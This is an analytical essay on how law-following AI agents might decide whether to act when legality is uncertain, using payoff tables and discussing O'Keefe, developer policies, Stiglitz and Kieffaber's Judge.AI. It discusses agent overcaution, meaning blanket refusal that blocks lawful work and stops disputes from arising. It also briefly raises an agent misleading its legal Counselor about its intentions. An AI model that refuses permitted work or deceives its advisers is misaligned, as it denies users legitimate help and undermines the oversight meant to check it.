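Suppose an act would bring a benefit of 20, but would cause a loss of 100 if it is unlawful. For 5, the agent can first get an answer that is certain to be right. The loss covers everyone affected and stays the same even if nobody is likely to sue, so this isn't the calculation that Holmes's bad man would make. If *q* is the chance that the act is unlawful, the choices are worth:

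- acting now: 20 − 100*q*
- asking first, and acting only if the answer is yes: 20(1 − *q*) − 5
- refusing: 0

| Rule | 30% chance of illegality | 10% chance of illegality |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse when in doubt | 0 | 0 |
| Act if legality is likelier than not | −10 | 10 |
| Weigh expected costs, without asking | 0 (refuses) | 10 (acts) |
| Follow the best reading | −10 if it permits the act, otherwise 0 | 10 if it permits the act, otherwise 0 |
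| Ask first | 9 | 13 |

Asking first is the best option in both columns. It lowers the payoff by 5, but it avoids the loss of 100 and keeps the benefit if the act turns out to be lawful. With these numbers, the agent should act without asking only if the chance that the act is illegal is below 6.25%, and should refuse without asking only if that chance is above 75%.

Acting whenever an action is more likely legal than not does badly because it ignores the stakes. An agent following this rule would still act at a 49% chance of illegality, for an expected loss of 29. The rule makes more sense when acting illegally would do about as much harm as refusing needlessly, as might be the case with a packet of batteries.

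Refusing when in doubt can do harm, even though its constant score of zero makes it look safe. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss weapons that choose their own targets under the laws of war. A weapon with permissive standards may kill civilians, while one that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target may leave the soldiers relying on it to die.

Weighing expected costs takes the stakes into account, but it treats breaking the law as permissible whenever the expected benefit is large enough. The philosopher Marshall Cohen, writing about civil disobedience, rejected the idea that the law merely gives people a choice between obeying it and accepting the penalty. The rule also favours users with more to gain. If the benefit were 60 instead of 20, the agent would act even if there were a 50% chance that the action was illegal.

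The score for following the best reading of the law depends on what "unlawful" means. If an act is unlawful when a court would rule against it, an agent that trusts its own reading over the forecast will usually lose. Dworkin would reply that the court may be wrong about the law, which is a fair point, but the user would still have to pay the judgment.

### When the answer is slow or the forecast is wrong

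The example assumes that the answer arrives immediately. Suppose instead that the benefit shrinks by 15% for each year of waiting, because competitors catch up or the user's need passes.

| Wait for an answer | Asking first, at 30% | Asking first, at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 13 |
| 1 year | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 7 years | −0.5 | 0.8 |

If the chance of illegality is 10%, acting now is worth 10, so a one-year wait removes nearly all the advantage of asking, and acting is better if the wait is longer. At 30%, asking is better than refusing for waits of up to nearly seven years.

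The agent's estimate of a 10% chance of illegality may also be wrong. If the true chance is 30%, acting is worth −10 instead of 10, while asking first with no delay is worth 9 instead of 13. The error reduces the value of acting five times as much as the value of asking. If an answer takes three years, an agent that trusts its 10% estimate will act, but it should wait for the answer if there is more than about a 22% chance that the true figure is 30%.

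Legal opinions can also be wrong. Suppose the agent can pay 5 for an opinion that is right nine times in ten, whether the act is legal or illegal. If the chance of illegality is 30%, asking has an expected value of 5.2 after the fee, which is better than refusing. If the chance is 10%, the expected value is 10.4, only slightly more than acting without the opinion.

### Where an answer could come from

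There are few quick ways to settle a legal question in the United States. A federal court can issue a *declaratory judgment*, which states the parties' legal rights without ordering anyone to do anything, but only if the parties already have a real dispute. The data company hiQ sued LinkedIn for a declaratory judgment in 2017, and almost five years later the Ninth Circuit was still deciding only whether hiQ had raised a serious question.

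Agencies usually answer faster than courts. The Internal Revenue Service can give a taxpayer a private letter ruling on a planned transaction, much like the French *rescrit*, though it may charge more than $30,000. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, write "no-action letters" in which they say they won't recommend enforcement against a plan. Such a letter doesn't prevent an investor from suing, and since *Loper Bright* a court need not accept the agency's reading of the statute.

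Federal courts don't give advisory opinions on hypothetical questions. Some state high courts do, but mostly to the governor or the legislature. An ordinary user who wants to ask first will therefore often have to consult a lawyer, whose answer is neither certain nor binding. Consulting a lawyer works best for large plans that can wait, such as a product launch, but poorly for the thousands of small decisions an agent makes in a day.

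### What proposals and developers say

O'Keefe combined several of these rules in *Law-Following AI 1*, a 2022 blog post that sketched how a law-following agent might decide whether to do something for its user. If the act is clearly illegal, the agent doesn't do it. If the act may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant information, without bias, to the Counselor, a legal expert that could be a human or another AI system. The Counselor estimates the expected legal consequences, and the agent weighs them against the benefit to the user. In all other cases, the agent acts.

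The Counselor is supposed to assume a fair dispute in which everyone knows all the facts, so an agent can't make an act look safer by planning to hide evidence. The agent could still mislead the Counselor about what it knows or intends, which O'Keefe recognised as an unsolved technical problem. He rejected simply minimising violations because this would make an agent too risk-averse to be useful.

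The sketch does not specify how likely illegality must be before an act counts as "maybe-illegal" or "clearly illegal". It also compares the legal consequences with the benefit to one person, so it favours users with more to gain. The later work on law-following AI puts more emphasis on refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues, quoting their 2025 article, say an agent should refuse an action that runs an "undue risk" of breaking the law. They think agents probably need not obey "perfectly", at least for many laws. People resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support, and legislators may never have meant some rules to apply so strictly.

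O'Keefe and colleagues also observed in 2025 that leading AI companies were already instructing their agents to follow the law. The constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 lists the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh, including privacy and creative freedom. Anthropic wants Claude to follow relevant laws as a conscientious professional would, and to refuse to help a business act illegally against its own users. Claude can raise concerns or decline when it is unsure. Anthropic doesn't treat legality as sufficient, and wants conscience to remain a safeguard in case the law permits something terrible.

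OpenAI is more categorical in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, it told them not to engage in illegal activity. In the first version, from May 2024, it had acknowledged that the question of which laws apply is often nuanced and promised further work on it.

Anthropic's approach is closer to weighing downsides, while OpenAI's is closer to a flat prohibition. But a prohibition on illegal acts doesn't settle what a model should do when nobody knows whether an act is illegal. In these versions, neither company said how likely an act must be to be illegal before its models should refuse, or which court's ruling they should try to predict.

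### When everyone relies on forecasts

Stiglitz accepts that better forecasts would help people obey the law and settle disputes cheaply. But he worries that people who rely on them too heavily will stop bringing the cases through which law develops. He expects this to slow legal change rather than end it. His concern covers ordinary cases as well as landmarks like *Brown v. Board of Education*, since courts mostly adapt the law in small steps, by explaining why an old decision doesn't fit new facts. Each settlement removes an opportunity to do this, along with a published explanation that others could have learned from.

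Law-following agents could make this worse, because an agent that refuses to act prevents a dispute from arising, whereas the people Stiglitz describes already have a dispute and choose not to litigate it.

The best reply is that the agent can refuse to do something and still help its user challenge the law. Filing a lawsuit that will probably fail is legal, and federal procedure expressly allows lawyers to make serious arguments for changing existing law. An agent that forecast a 90% chance of defeat in *Brown* should have told the families so and still helped them write the complaint. A lawsuit isn't always possible, because federal courts may turn away people who face no real threat of enforcement. Someone may then have to break a doubtful law to test it, as Dworkin's dissenters did.

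Copies of one model share its mistakes, and O'Keefe and colleagues add that the copies also apply the interpretive method its designers chose, automatically and on a large scale. A fixed threshold can also turn a small change in a forecast into a large change in behavior. If a million agents act whenever an action is more likely than not to be legal, a minor ruling that lowers their forecast from 51% to 49% would make them all stop on the same day, even though the law is almost as uncertain as before.

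Weighing the stakes would lessen this effect, because users with different amounts to lose would stop at different points. Using several independently developed models would reduce shared mistakes, but by less than one might expect if the developers train them on the same opinions and commentaries.

Forecasts can also change what they are meant to predict. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what others in the business do. The workshop proceedings describe research in which jurors gave much more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness. Language models showed a similar pattern. Suppose agents wrongly predict that courts will require an expensive security check, and every company adopts it as a result. A jury may then find a company careless for omitting the check because it has become common, which would make the prediction come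 true.

Judges may defer to forecasts as well. Stiglitz quotes Chief Justice Roberts's remark in March 2026 that ruling against a confident algorithm might take "a great deal of courage". If judges did defer, the model's record would keep improving, but developers could learn less and less from it about whether the model's reading of the law was correct.

Stiglitz thinks a decline in rulings might partly correct itself. Fewer rulings would mean poorer data and worse forecasts, so people would misjudge their chances and go to court more often. This could work for litigants but not for agents that refuse in advance, because a mistaken refusal produces no lawsuit.

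He also suggests that courts could control how predictable they are by changing when they name panels or by issuing more unsigned opinions, which reveal less about individual judges. The D.C. Circuit names its panels about two months before oral argument, while some other circuits wait until that morning. Neither change would make much difference to an agent that acts before anyone has sued and already ignores which judges will hear the case. Litigating a sample of the questions on which such agents routinely refuse would be more useful to them. A regulator or a public-interest group could pay for this, since no single user has much reason to.

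### A judge that answers in advance

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber proposes to remove the problem by having a machine make the ruling. He imagines a democracy founded in 2030, in which people write the statutes and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. A citizen types in what she plans to do and learns whether it is legal. If the state later prosecutes her for it, Judge.AI must give the same answer. Nobody would need a lawyer, and a citizen who disliked an answer could ask the legislature to change the statute.

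Kieffaber aims his argument at textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute rather than its purpose. He claims their only real goal is predictability, so they should welcome Judge.AI. When a statute's words don't settle a question, he says, the machine could flip a coin, as long as it announced the result before anyone acted and never changed it.

As the coin example shows, a binding ruling protects the person who relies on it even if it is arbitrary, whereas a forecast is useful only if it is accurate. In the worked example, if rulings were free and immediate, asking for one would be worth 14 at a 30% chance of illegality and 18 at a 10% chance, so an agent would never have a reason to guess.

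American judges can't answer legal questions before a case arises because of the ban on advisory opinions, which Kieffaber traces to a 1793 letter in which the justices declined to answer President Washington's legal questions. He thinks the ban makes sense only for human judges, who would pick the questions they liked and contradict each other, and that a single machine could answer everyone consistently.

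Kieffaber's claim about textualists is doubtful, because many of them also want courts to carry out what elected legislators decided, and flipping a coin doesn't do that. He replies that the legislature could correct any answer it disliked. But Congress rarely overrides even the courts of appeals, and it would have far more answers to review.

Kieffaber takes more seriously the worry that whoever maintains Judge.AI would have enormous power. He replies that a language model is very hard to manipulate secretly because it learns from so much text. That is too optimistic, since a developer can change a model's answers through later training or hidden instructions. He also suggests new checks and balances for the technicians, which would be essential.

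Judge.AI would also have to rule before the citizen acts. She may describe her plan badly or change it halfway through, and then someone must decide whether the ruling still covers her. Kieffaber asks readers to assume that the machine works, but even a perfect machine would have this problem, because it comes from the citizen's description.

An agency could try a more modest version without replacing any judges. It could let a model answer questions about the agency's own rules, promise not to penalise anyone who described the facts honestly and relied on the answer, and leave everyone free to challenge the answer in court. A user's agent could then get an answer within seconds before acting. Other people could still sue the user, and courts would still have cases through which to develop the law.
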